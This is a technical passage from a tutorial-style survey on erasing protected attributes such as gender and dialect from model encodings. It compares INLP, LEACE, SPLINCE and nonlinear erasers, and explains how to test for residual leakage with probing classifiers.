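Adversarial training on top of a frozen model takes much less computation than retraining the model. But the model's own embeddings don't change, so they reveal protected attributes as much as before to any other system that uses them.

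### Recognising failed training

Several failures look like success if one watches a single number:

| Observation | Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary at chance | The adversary is weak or lags behind the encoder | Freeze the encoder and train new attackers |
| Adversary well below chance | The encoder has swapped the groups | Reverse the answers: 30% becomes 70% |
| No leakage and no gap | All texts have nearly the same encoding | Look at target accuracy and at how often the model predicts each class |
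| Small gap | Levelling down | Compare each group's TPR with that of a model trained without an adversary |
| Similar prediction rates in both groups | Training aimed at equalised odds but reached demographic parity | Compute the gap for each criterion |

Zhang and colleagues had the last of these problems on the Adult data. They fixed it by gradually raising $\alpha$ during training while shrinking the step size.

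An average over several training runs can hide one that failed. In the 2022 experiments by Han and colleagues, the standard adversary had a mean accuracy of 68.1% on tweets over five runs, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points. Its fairness score, 100 minus the gap, averaged 92.9 with a standard deviation of 4.1. Four runs with 72.6% accuracy and a score of 91.2, plus one failed run with 50% accuracy and a score of 100, would give almost exactly these figures. If that is what happened, the failed run made the method look less accurate and fairer than it usually is. Reporting each run separately avoids both errors.

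A slow start is not necessarily a collapse, as Elazar and Goldberg's five adversaries showed, so it is worth waiting several passes before stopping a run. Raising $\lambda$ gradually gives the classifier time to learn first. Ganin and Lempitsky used

$$\lambda_t = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10t}} - 1$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

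The final value of $\lambda$ needs to be searched over a wide range, because its effect can reverse. In the diverse-adversaries study, Han and colleagues found that raising the weight of a single adversary from 0.01 to about 1 narrowed both gaps and made the classifier more accurate on AAE and SAE tweets alike. Above about 16, the bias grew again. Tuning also affects comparisons between methods. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) acknowledges that INLP and diverse adversaries both do better with a larger tuning budget than the one it used.

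## Choosing a newer eraser

INLP can take hundreds of rounds to hide gender from linear classifiers, although deleting a single direction is enough for an attribute with two groups. Newer linear methods find that direction without a long search. Nonlinear methods try to hide the attribute from every kind of classifier, which usually lowers accuracy on the target task more than linear methods do.

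### Why INLP deletes more than it must

Let $Z_j$ be 1 for members of group $j$ and 0 for everyone else. The covariance between the $i$-th number in the encoding and membership of group $j$ is

$$\text{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z = j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

These values form a table $\Sigma_{XZ}$, with one row per number in the encoding and one column per group. The table is all zeros exactly when every group has the same average encoding, which is the condition for linear guardedness. A linear edit that multiplies every encoding by a matrix $P$ changes the table to $P\Sigma_{XZ}$. *LEACE* therefore proves that the edit achieves linear guardedness if and only if $P$ turns every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ into zeros. With two groups, both columns lie along the difference between the group averages, so the edit only has to remove that direction. With $K$ groups, it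 has to remove at most $K - 1$ directions.

INLP's classifier usually finds a direction that doesn't match the difference between the groups' average encodings, so part of that difference remains after the first round. INLP reaches linear guardedness only once the deleted directions together span the whole difference, and by then it may have deleted a lot of unrelated information.

The same argument applies within each profession, where the class-by-class variant of INLP is meant to remove gender information. With 28 professions and two genders, deleting at most 28 directions would equalise the genders' averages in every profession, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds. But the averages for small professions are noisy, so some of these directions would partly reflect chance.

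### R-LACE and spectral removal

Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE), from the 2022 paper by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, fixes the number of deleted directions $k$ in advance and looks for the best projection of that size. It sets up a game between a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_i \ell\big(z_i,\ \theta^{\top} P x_i\big)$$

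Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on the attribute and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of orthogonal projections that delete $k$ directions. This resembles adversarial training, except that the encoder stays frozen and the projection and classifier are both linear. Gradient methods can't search $\mathcal{P}_k$ easily, because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes such averages and converts the result to a projection at the end.

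For two groups and $k = 1$, the theorem in *LEACE* makes this search unnecessary. Only one orthogonal projection that removes a single direction achieves linear guardedness, and it removes the difference between the group averages.

Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL) uses a singular value decomposition of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to rank directions in the encodings by how strongly they covary with the attribute, then deletes the top $k$. With two groups and $k = 1$, this is the same projection that Haghighatkhah and colleagues used. If it deletes enough directions, SAL achieves linear guardedness for any number of groups.

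### LEACE

Many linear edits satisfy the condition $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$, including one that turns every encoding into zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the encodings least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. Its formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big), \qquad W = \big(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\big)^{+}$$

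where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance of the encodings with themselves. Reading from right to left, the formula subtracts the average encoding and multiplies by $W$, which rescales the encodings so that they vary equally in all directions. It then keeps only the part that covaries with the attribute ($P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ projects onto those directions), undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from $x$.

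For two groups coded as a single number $z$, let $\sigma$ be the covariance of the encoding with $z$. If $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible, the formula becomes

$$r(x) = x - \sigma\, \frac{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\sigma}$$

The fraction is a linear estimate of the attribute from the encoding, and $\sigma$ is the direction in which the attribute shifts the encodings. LEACE therefore estimates the attribute along one direction and subtracts it along another, while INLP uses the classifier's direction for both.

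The earlier example of encodings of the form $(z + n,\ n)$ shows the difference. Gender is $z = 1$ for women and $z = -1$ for men, in equal numbers, and $n$ is unrelated information spread evenly between −1 and 1. The covariances are

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

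The fraction is the first number minus the second, which is exactly $z$. LEACE subtracts it from the first number and leaves $(n, n)$. Take a woman and a man who both have $n = 0.4$:

| | Woman | Man | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoding | (1.4, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0.4) | 0 |
| INLP, one round | (0.9, 0.9) | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.50 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.67 |
| SAL | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) | 1.33 |
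| LEACE | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.00 |

One round of INLP changes the encodings less than LEACE does, but leaves gender still detectable. Of the edits in the table that hide gender, LEACE makes the smallest change. Here it also hides gender from nonlinear classifiers, because gender only shifted the average encoding.

Fitting LEACE takes a single calculation, and applying it to new texts requires no group labels. But its guarantee of removing all linear information about the group is exact only for the covariances used in the formula. If these come from a small sample, or if the new texts come from a different source, some linear information can remain.

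### Preserving covariance with the target

LEACE ignores the target label, which is a problem when the label is correlated with the attribute. Consider the tweets at a skew of 0.8. Let $z$ be 1 for AAE and −1 for SAE, let $y$ be 1 for happy and −1 for sad, and suppose the encoding is simply $(z, y)$. The correlation between $z$ and $y$ is 0.6, so the average encodings of the two dialects differ in the sentiment number as well. LEACE produces

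$$(0,\ y - 0.6z)$$

The covariance between the second number and sentiment has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to prevent this. Their method, SPLINCE, requires

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$$

where $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance between the encoding and the target label, and it chooses the smallest change that satisfies both. This is possible only if no direction lies in the span of both covariance tables. For the tweets, SPLINCE gives

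$$\frac{y - 0.6z}{0.64}\,(0.6,\ 1)$$

and the covariance of the second number with sentiment is 1 again.

Both results depend only on $y - 0.6z$, so SPLINCE keeps no information that LEACE loses. This is true whenever two projections $P$ and $P'$ map the same directions to zero. $P'$ also removes the part of $x$ that $P$ removes, so $P'x = P'Px$, and each result can be computed from the other. A newly fitted linear layer can therefore make the same predictions from either. SPLINCE is useful when the later layers must stay fixed, or when regularisation stops a new layer from using the large weights it would need to undo the shrinkage.

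With either method, a nonlinear attacker could still identify the dialect of every tweet, because $y - 0.6z$ is 0.4 or −1.6 for AAE tweets and 1.6 or −0.4 for SAE tweets.

### Nonlinear erasers

An early way to remove nonlinear information was to adapt INLP. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, train a neural network $f$ to predict the attribute and move each encoding towards the network's decision boundary, where $f(x) = 0$:

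$$x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The method then trains a new network and repeats the process. If the network $f$ is linear and has no constant term, each step is the INLP projection. The method also has INLP's main weakness, since hiding the attribute from one network doesn't guarantee that the next will fail to predict it.

Later methods compare the groups' whole distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(x, x')$ be a similarity score that is 1 for identical encodings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from one group and $u$ and $u'$ from the other,

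$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(u, u')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, u)]$$

This distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, provided $k$ is a suitable function such as the Gaussian. The method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that makes the distance small, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Applying a version of LEACE first improved the results, apparently because the matching step had trouble removing strong linear signals.

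*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which for two groups is a constant multiple of the squared MMD. Each network lowers the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original encoding high. A second step finds functions of the output that carry useful information but don't covary with the attribute, and passes them to the next network. Obliviator can also use target labels to help select what to keep.

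Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder $e$ compresses the original vector $x$, and a decoder $d$ tries to reconstruct $x$ from the compressed vector and the group label $c$:

$$\lVert x - d(e(x),\, c) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{HSIC}(e(x),\, c)$$

The decoder receives the group label separately, so the compressed vector doesn't need to contain it. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the compressed vector is independent of the group, it retains at least as much information about $x$ as any other group-independent vector computed from $x$.

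The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. In the biographies, profession is correlated with gender, so this assumption fails. Simai and colleagues simulated such violations by making the attribute depend on one of three hidden factors. Their method still removed the attribute, but it lost more information about that factor as the dependence grew. It preserved information about the other two almost perfectly.

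These are results for gender and profession in the biographies, using frozen BERT encodings. Always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time.

| | Gender recovered | Profession accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
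| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

FaRM and KRaM are earlier neural-network methods that spread out the encodings within each group. The two studies used different attackers, so the table doesn't show that LEOPARD beats Obliviator. The autoencoder's 13-point advantage over Obliviator with labels is more informative, because Simai and colleagues tested both methods against the same attackers. They trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, which probably makes all their figures somewhat optimistic.

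The advantage also held with newer language models. On DeepSeek encodings, with gender recovery at about 57%, the autoencoder kept 76.3% profession accuracy, compared with 50% to 70% for Obliviator. On tweets, it did about as well as Obliviator with target labels at detecting mentions of other users, and better on sentiment when leakage was low. Some information about dialect remained. A statistical test on the sentiment tweets detected dependence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but in 10 of 20 samples of 5,000.

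No method is best on every dataset. On tweets balanced for dialect and sentiment, Saillenfest and Lemberger found that FaRM and KRaM reduced dialect recovery to 53.7% and lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD did worse on both, with dialect recovery at 57.2% and sentiment accuracy at 70.2%. They attribute LEOPARD's weaker results to its linear projection, which has to delete many dimensions when the attribute is encoded nonlinearly.

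Complete removal may also be unnecessary for a fairer classifier. Keeping 350 dimensions with LEOPARD reduced the RMS gap on biographies from 15.6 points to 10.4, with profession accuracy at 72.7%. Keeping only 50 reduced the gap to 8.2 but lowered accuracy by a further 18.6 points. The last part of the removal is also slow. On one graphics card, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce gender recovery in the biographies from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance.

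### Erasers that use the predicted group

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) fits a separate transformation for each group so that both groups end up with nearly the same bell-shaped distribution. For a new text, the method predicts the group from the encoding, then applies that group's transformation. Profession accuracy on the biographies fell from 80.0% to 70.2%, and the RMS gap fell from 16.4 to 9.1 points. KRaM reduced the gap further, to 5.6 points, but its accuracy was only 51.2%.

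The method was less successful on tweets, where accuracy fell to 71.0% and the gap was 9.4, both worse than FaRM's results. This is probably because dialect is harder to predict than gender, and each wrong prediction sends a tweet through the wrong transformation. An organisation may also be reluctant to use a system that has to infer each applicant's gender to hide it.

Running one group's transformation backwards turns the encoding of a woman's biography into approximately what it would be if the same biography described a man, and vice versa. Saillenfest used this to double a training set by adding, for each encoding, a counterpart from the other group with the same target label. A classifier trained on the larger set works on ordinary encodings, so nothing has to be erased or predicted when it is used. On tweets, this reduced the gap from 15.5 to 10.9 points and accuracy from 75.8% to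 75.6%. On biographies, it reduced the gap from 17.1 to 10.5 points and accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%. The encodings still reveal the attribute, so the technique suits someone who wants a smaller gap but doesn't need to hide group membership.

### Obliviator on skewed data

How much nonlinear removal reduces accuracy on the target depends heavily on how strongly the attribute and the target are associated. Akbari and colleagues tested this on DeepMoji encodings of tweets, varying the skew and recording sentiment accuracy and the RMS gap as Obliviator removed more information about race. The version they tested did not use sentiment labels.

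| | Skew 0.5 | Skew 0.6 | Skew 0.7 | Skew 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy before removal | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| With race recovery at 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| With race recovery at 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| With race recovery at 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |
| RMS gap before removal | 13.6 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 38.2 |
| With race recovery at 65% | 9.2 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
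| With race recovery at 55% | 9.1 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Reducing race recovery to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point on balanced data and by 14.6 points at a skew of 0.8. Akbari and colleagues explain that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how race and the encoding are related.

Most of this loss was probably unavoidable, because sentiment itself reveals race in skewed data, as with the clue-only encoding. At a skew of 0.8, if an encoding reveals the right sentiment a share $a$ of the time in both dialects, an attacker who guesses AAE for happy tweets and SAE for sad ones is right with probability

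$$0.8a + 0.2(1 - a) = 0.2 + 0.6a$$

Keeping this at 55% limits $a$ to at most 58.3%. The same calculation gives a limit of 62.5% at a skew of 0.7. Akbari and colleagues measured 57.8% and 62.8%. The close match may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the attacker's test data have the same skew and that sentiment errors are equally common in both dialects.

The last stage of removal also did little for fairness. At a skew of 0.8, reducing race recovery from 65% to 55% lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and left the gap almost unchanged. At a skew of 0.6, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and slightly widened the gap. Anyone who wants a smaller gap should therefore measure it at several strengths of removal and stop when it no longer shrinks.

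### Erasure without group labels

All these methods need group labels to fit the eraser, and many organisations don't have such labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels with text that people have written about themselves. The data are answers from four Stack Exchange communities, and the target task is to predict whether an answer will get a high score. Many users' profiles have an "About Me" section, which may mention a country, a degree or a native language.

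Their method, H-SAL, is SAL with profile text in place of the attribute. A language model turns each answer, together with its question, into a vector $x$, and a text encoder turns the author's profile into a vector $h$. H-SAL then computes how the two covary over $n$ examples,

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^{\top}$$

and deletes the top $k$ directions from the answers' vectors. A single run can reduce information about several attributes at once. A new answer needs no profile, since the finished eraser is an ordinary projection.

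Shao and colleagues tested the effect on five attributes: display name, gender, country, reputation and level of activity on the site. They inferred gender by matching display names to lists of baby names, so the gender labels are rough. No user appeared in both the training and test data, so a model could not succeed by remembering individuals. Profile text often matched the real labels at reducing bias, and sometimes did better.

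H-SAL can remove only what the profile and the answer have in common. Shao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the correlation between the answers and the attribute, based on how strongly each correlates with the profiles. In the best case, where the relevant directions line up perfectly, correlations $a$ and $b$ guarantee a correlation of at least

$$\max\big\{0,\ ab - \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}\big\}$$

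The bound is 0.62 when both correlations are 0.9 and falls to zero when both are 0.7. Moderate correlations therefore don't guarantee that the profiles point to the right directions, so the method has to be tested on the data at hand.

Profiles also describe expertise, so deleting what the profile and the answer share could remove evidence of quality along with evidence of background. For example, one user in the dataset mentions a degree in linguistics, which may well be connected with writing good answers about English. The method also has no natural stopping point, because the covariance is spread over many directions instead of the one or two that a group label would produce. A small labelled sample is still needed to choose $k$ and check the TPR gap and accuracy of each group.

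### Language models that screen job applicants

Large language models can assess a résumé without a separate classifier. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested several models on hiring decisions. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably prevent this.

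Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal vectors. They found directions associated with race and gender using a simple artificial dataset, and replaced each vector's component along those directions with a constant. If $u$ is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and $m$ is a fixed reference vector, the edit is

$$x - (u \cdot x)\,u + (u \cdot m)\,u$$

The constant keeps the edited vectors close to the values that later layers normally receive, which matters because nobody retrains those layers. The edit usually reduced the difference in interview rates to below 1% and always to below 2.5%, with little effect on the models' general performance.

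The nonlinear layers after an edit may recover the attribute, so *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE to each layer in turn. Each edit is fitted on the output of the layers already edited.

The hiring experiments measured selection rates, not accuracy. Résumés that differ only in signs of race or gender should get the same decision, so a difference between groups is evidence of bias. But the experiments had no data on which candidates would have done the job well, so equal interview rates don't show that a model picks qualified candidates from either group more accurately than before.

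### Comparison

An eraser should be no stronger than its use requires. If one organisation controls the whole system and the final layer is linear, LEACE is a sensible default. Nonlinear removal makes more sense when others will receive the encodings and can train any classifier on them.

| | Labels needed | Guarantee | What is lost | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, class by class | Group and target | None for a fixed number of rounds | Often hundreds of dimensions | As a baseline, or for gradual removal within classes |
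| R-LACE | Group | None for the approximate search | The chosen number of dimensions | To reproduce earlier work |
| SAL | Group | Linear guardedness, if it deletes enough directions | Everything along those directions | When a simple orthogonal projection is required |
| LEACE | Group | Linear guardedness with the smallest change | Target information that covaries with the group | When the next layer is linear |
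| SPLINCE | Group and target | Linear guardedness and unchanged covariance with the target | The same information as LEACE, with larger changes to the encodings | When later layers can't be refitted |
| Obliviator | Group, target optional | None for the trained network | Much target accuracy on skewed data | When target labels are available and attackers may be nonlinear |
| Conditional autoencoder | Group | Independence and maximum retention, under ideal conditions | Whatever is tied to the attribute | When attackers may be nonlinear and the target task is unknown |
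| H-SAL | None, but needs profile text | None for any particular attribute | Possibly signs of expertise | When group labels are too scarce to fit an eraser |

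## Testing whether the attribute can still be recovered

A removal method's guarantee covers only certain classifiers, and often only the data used to fit the method. The attribute may still be recoverable from new texts or by a stronger classifier, which can be tested by training new classifiers to predict it from the finished encodings.

### The attack, step by step

1. Freeze the encoder and any eraser, and compute the encodings.
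2. Set aside texts that neither the encoder nor the eraser has seen, and split them into training, development and test parts for the attackers. Keep all texts by or about one person in the same part.
3. Balance each part so that every target class contains the groups in equal numbers.
4. Train several kinds of attacker from scratch, at least one linear and one nonlinear, and pick the best on the development part.
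5. Compare its test accuracy with the majority guess, and with that of attackers trained on shuffled group labels.
6. Repeat the attack within each target class.

The attacker learns from a frozen encoder, whereas the adversary has to learn while the encoder is still changing. This is why Elazar and Goldberg's attacker could predict race from the encodings even when their adversary did no better than chance.

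Testing on new texts matters because an eraser can appear to work perfectly on the data it was fitted to. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to image encodings of faces, using 85 pairs of target and attribute. A linear attacker trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is mathematically guaranteed. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, and nonlinear ones averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

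Balancing the attacker's data prevents it from scoring well by predicting the target. On tweets with a skew of 0.8, an encoding that reveals only the true sentiment lets an attacker guess the dialect correctly 80% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested their attackers on balanced data, even when the encoder had learned from skewed data. However, a balanced test doesn't measure how often someone could guess the group in the real, skewed population, so a separate test is needed if that matters too.

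Testing with several kinds of attacker can reveal when a method works against only one kind. Iskander and colleagues attacked GloVe word vectors with a linear support vector machine and a nonlinear one. After INLP, the linear attacker recovered gender 55.0% of the time and the nonlinear one 94.4%, higher than the 85.0% for a small network in the original INLP experiment. Their own nonlinear method did slightly worse than INLP against the linear attacker, at 56.6%, but much better against the nonlinear one, at 69.9%. Akbari and colleagues also tested Obliviator against a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a network with five hidden layers.

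The choice of attacker can also affect comparisons between methods. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied language models that guess personal attributes from edited text. Switching to another family of models changed the result in 124 of 504 comparisons between edited versions. In only five of these did the other version now look more private. In the remaining 119, a difference became or stopped being statistically detectable.

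The majority guess is the right baseline for accuracy, but a score below it does not necessarily mean the attribute is hidden. With two equal groups, an attacker with 42.8% accuracy, like one of Elazar and Goldberg's, becomes 57.2% accurate if its answers are reversed. In an extreme case, Duong and colleagues replaced words that revealed a patient's sex with their opposites, such as "he" for "she". The language model assigned the true sex an average probability of only 0.252, so the text appeared very private on several common measures. Once they told the model about the swap, the probability rose to 0.769. An attacker trained on labelled encodings would normally learn such a reversal, so the problem mainly affects attackers trained elsewhere.

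Training the attacker on shuffled labels shows how high a score can get by chance. When He and colleagues shuffled the attribute within each target class in the attacker's training data, the 97.5th percentile of the within-class AUROC was about 0.52 for faces but 0.58 for a smaller collection of chest X-rays. A score of 0.55 would therefore be evidence of leakage for the faces but not for the X-rays.

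Testing within each class finds signals that cancel out across classes, as in the earlier example of nurses and surgeons. Scores for individual classes are worth reporting because an average can hide one class where the attribute is still easy to recover, though scores for small classes will be noisy.

### Measured leakage as a lower bound

If an attack recovers the attribute, the encoding contains information about it, unless the result is due to chance variation in the test. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a better attacker or one with more training data might have succeeded. Measured leakage is therefore a lower bound on what someone could recover.

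The same point can be put in bits. Let $\mathcal{H}(Z)$ be the uncertainty about the group before seeing the encoding, which is 1 bit for two equal groups, and let $L_{att}$ be the attacker's expected cross-entropy loss on new texts, also in bits. The information $I(H; Z)$ that the encoding carries about the group satisfies

$$I(H; Z) \ge \mathcal{H}(Z) - L_{att}$$

since no attacker can have a lower expected loss than the uncertainty that remains after seeing the encoding. An attacker with a loss of 0.9 bits shows that the encoding carries at least 0.1 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for using the best-performing classifier available, even a complex one, because it gives a tighter estimate.

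A low score therefore can't be put directly into Madras and colleagues' bound on the demographic parity gap, which requires the accuracy of the best possible adversary.

### Description length

The attacker's accuracy doesn't show how much data or how complex a model the attacker needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort as the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the encodings, but only Alice has the group labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier it is to predict the labels from the encodings, the shorter her message can be.

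In the version that is easiest to run, called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ groups. Both then train the same attacker on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If $\theta_i$ is the attacker trained on the first $t_i$ texts, and $h_j$ and $z_j$ are the encoding and group of text $j$, the total length is

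$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_j \mid h_j)$$

where $t_S$ is the number of texts. Voita and Titov made the first block 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount sent at each step.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 texts from two groups. With one encoding, the attacker gives the true group a probability of 0.5 for each of the first 100 texts and 0.9 for each later text, so the message takes 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits. With another encoding, the attacker needs 500 texts to reach 0.9, and the message takes 500 + 500 × 0.152 = 576 bits. The two attackers end up equally accurate, but the attribute is much harder to extract from the second encoding.

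Voita and Titov tested code length on the language model ELMo. They trained classifiers to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag they had assigned to the word at random, using ELMo's vectors. At the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%) because the classifier could memorise which tag went with which word. The code was also longer for the random tags (302 kilobits against 173), which correctly reflects their lack of structure. Code length varied less between training runs than accuracy did. In a blog post on the method, Voita (2020) reports that changing the random seed was enough to reverse which of two layers had the higher accuracy, but did not change their ranking by code length.

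In attribute removal, a good encoding gives a long code for the group and a short one for the target. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report code length beside the attacker's F1 score because it can distinguish encodings on which attackers score about the same. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022), which introduced FaRM, reports code length beside a nonlinear attacker's accuracy. Some papers instead report compression, the code length without any prediction divided by the length achieved, so a higher number for the group means more leakage. Raw code lengths are comparable only when computed on the same number of texts.

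A long code does not prove that the attribute has been removed. If the attacker's final accuracy is high, anyone with enough labelled texts can still recover the attribute. Code length, like accuracy, also depends on the kind of attacker, so a linear attacker can produce a long code for an attribute that a nonlinear attacker would learn to predict quickly.

### What linear guardedness promises for the final classifier

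Many people use a linear eraser to keep the predictions of a linear classifier trained on the erased encodings from revealing anything about the group. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that this works for two-class decisions under certain assumptions, but can fail with more classes.

With a yes-or-no classifier and two groups, an attacker who sees only the prediction can guess one group for "yes" and the other for "no", do the opposite, or always guess the same group. Each of these rules is a linear classifier of the encoding. If no linear classifier beats the majority guess, no rule based on the prediction can either.

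The proof assumes guardedness against attackers that use a cut-off, so equal group averages are not enough. In the earlier example with a single number per text, a yes-or-no classifier with a cut-off at −0.5 would reveal the group almost perfectly, and LEACE's guarantee does not rule this out.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect removal. If the groups are equally large and no linear attacker is right more than $50\% + \varepsilon$ of the time, the shares of the two groups that receive the favourable answer differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. (They write the bound as $4\varepsilon$ because they add the differences for "yes" and "no".) If the best linear attacker is right 52% of the time, the shares can differ by at most four percentage points, however unevenly the groups are spread across the target classes. The bound limits the demographic parity gap but not the TPR gap.

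With more than two classes, the final layer can combine several linear boundaries. Suppose that a quarter of all biographies have each of these encodings:

| | Encoding | Gender | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | (1, 1) | Woman | 1 |
| Second quarter | (−1, 1) | Man | 2 |
| Third quarter | (−1, −1) | Woman | 3 |
| Last quarter | (1, −1) | Man | 4 |

The encodings for men and for women both average (0, 0), so a logistic regression for gender gives everyone a 50% probability of being either gender. But a four-class final layer whose weight vectors are the four encodings predicts a different class for each encoding, so anyone who sees the predicted class can tell the person's gender.

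Whether the encodings in this example are guarded also depends on the definition. A line that cuts off one corner identifies gender correctly 75% of the time, so the encodings are guarded in terms of loss but not accuracy. If the groups are equally large and no line does better than chance, their encodings have identical distributions and no final layer can leak gender. But attackers are usually fitted by minimising a loss, so failing to find a line that does better than chance doesn't show that none exists.

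Ravfogel and colleagues tested the theory on BERT encodings of biographies after removing gender with R-LACE. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished between two professions revealed little about gender in their predictions, across 15 random pairs of professions. The researchers then trained classifiers with more classes specifically to reveal gender, and four to eight classes were enough to recover it almost completely. Because these classes did not correspond to professions, the experiment shows that a linear layer could reveal gender, but not that a normal profession classifier does.

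Trying to recover the attribute from the predictions is worthwhile, as well as from the encodings. On tweets, INLP left much less dialect information in the encoding than a single adversary did, but Han and colleagues found that the predictions leaked more after INLP, at 66.2% against 61.5%. The encoding result should matter more to someone who shares encodings, and the prediction result to someone who shares only decisions. Neither result measures errors, and Ravfogel and colleagues cite several studies that found a weak or inconsistent link between bias in encodings and bias in predictions.

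### Leakage within a target class

The main experiment by He and colleagues concerns a hospital that shares encodings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. No eraser can prevent this if recipients are meant to learn the diagnosis, so the study measures what the encoding reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals.

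For this, the attacker receives the encoding and the true diagnosis, and its score counts only comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis. If $AUC_y$ is the AUROC among patients in class $y$, and $n_{y1}$ and $n_{y0}$ are the numbers with and without a tube, the within-class score is

$$AUC_{within} = \frac{\sum_y n_{y1}n_{y0}\, AUC_y}{\sum_y n_{y1}n_{y0}}$$

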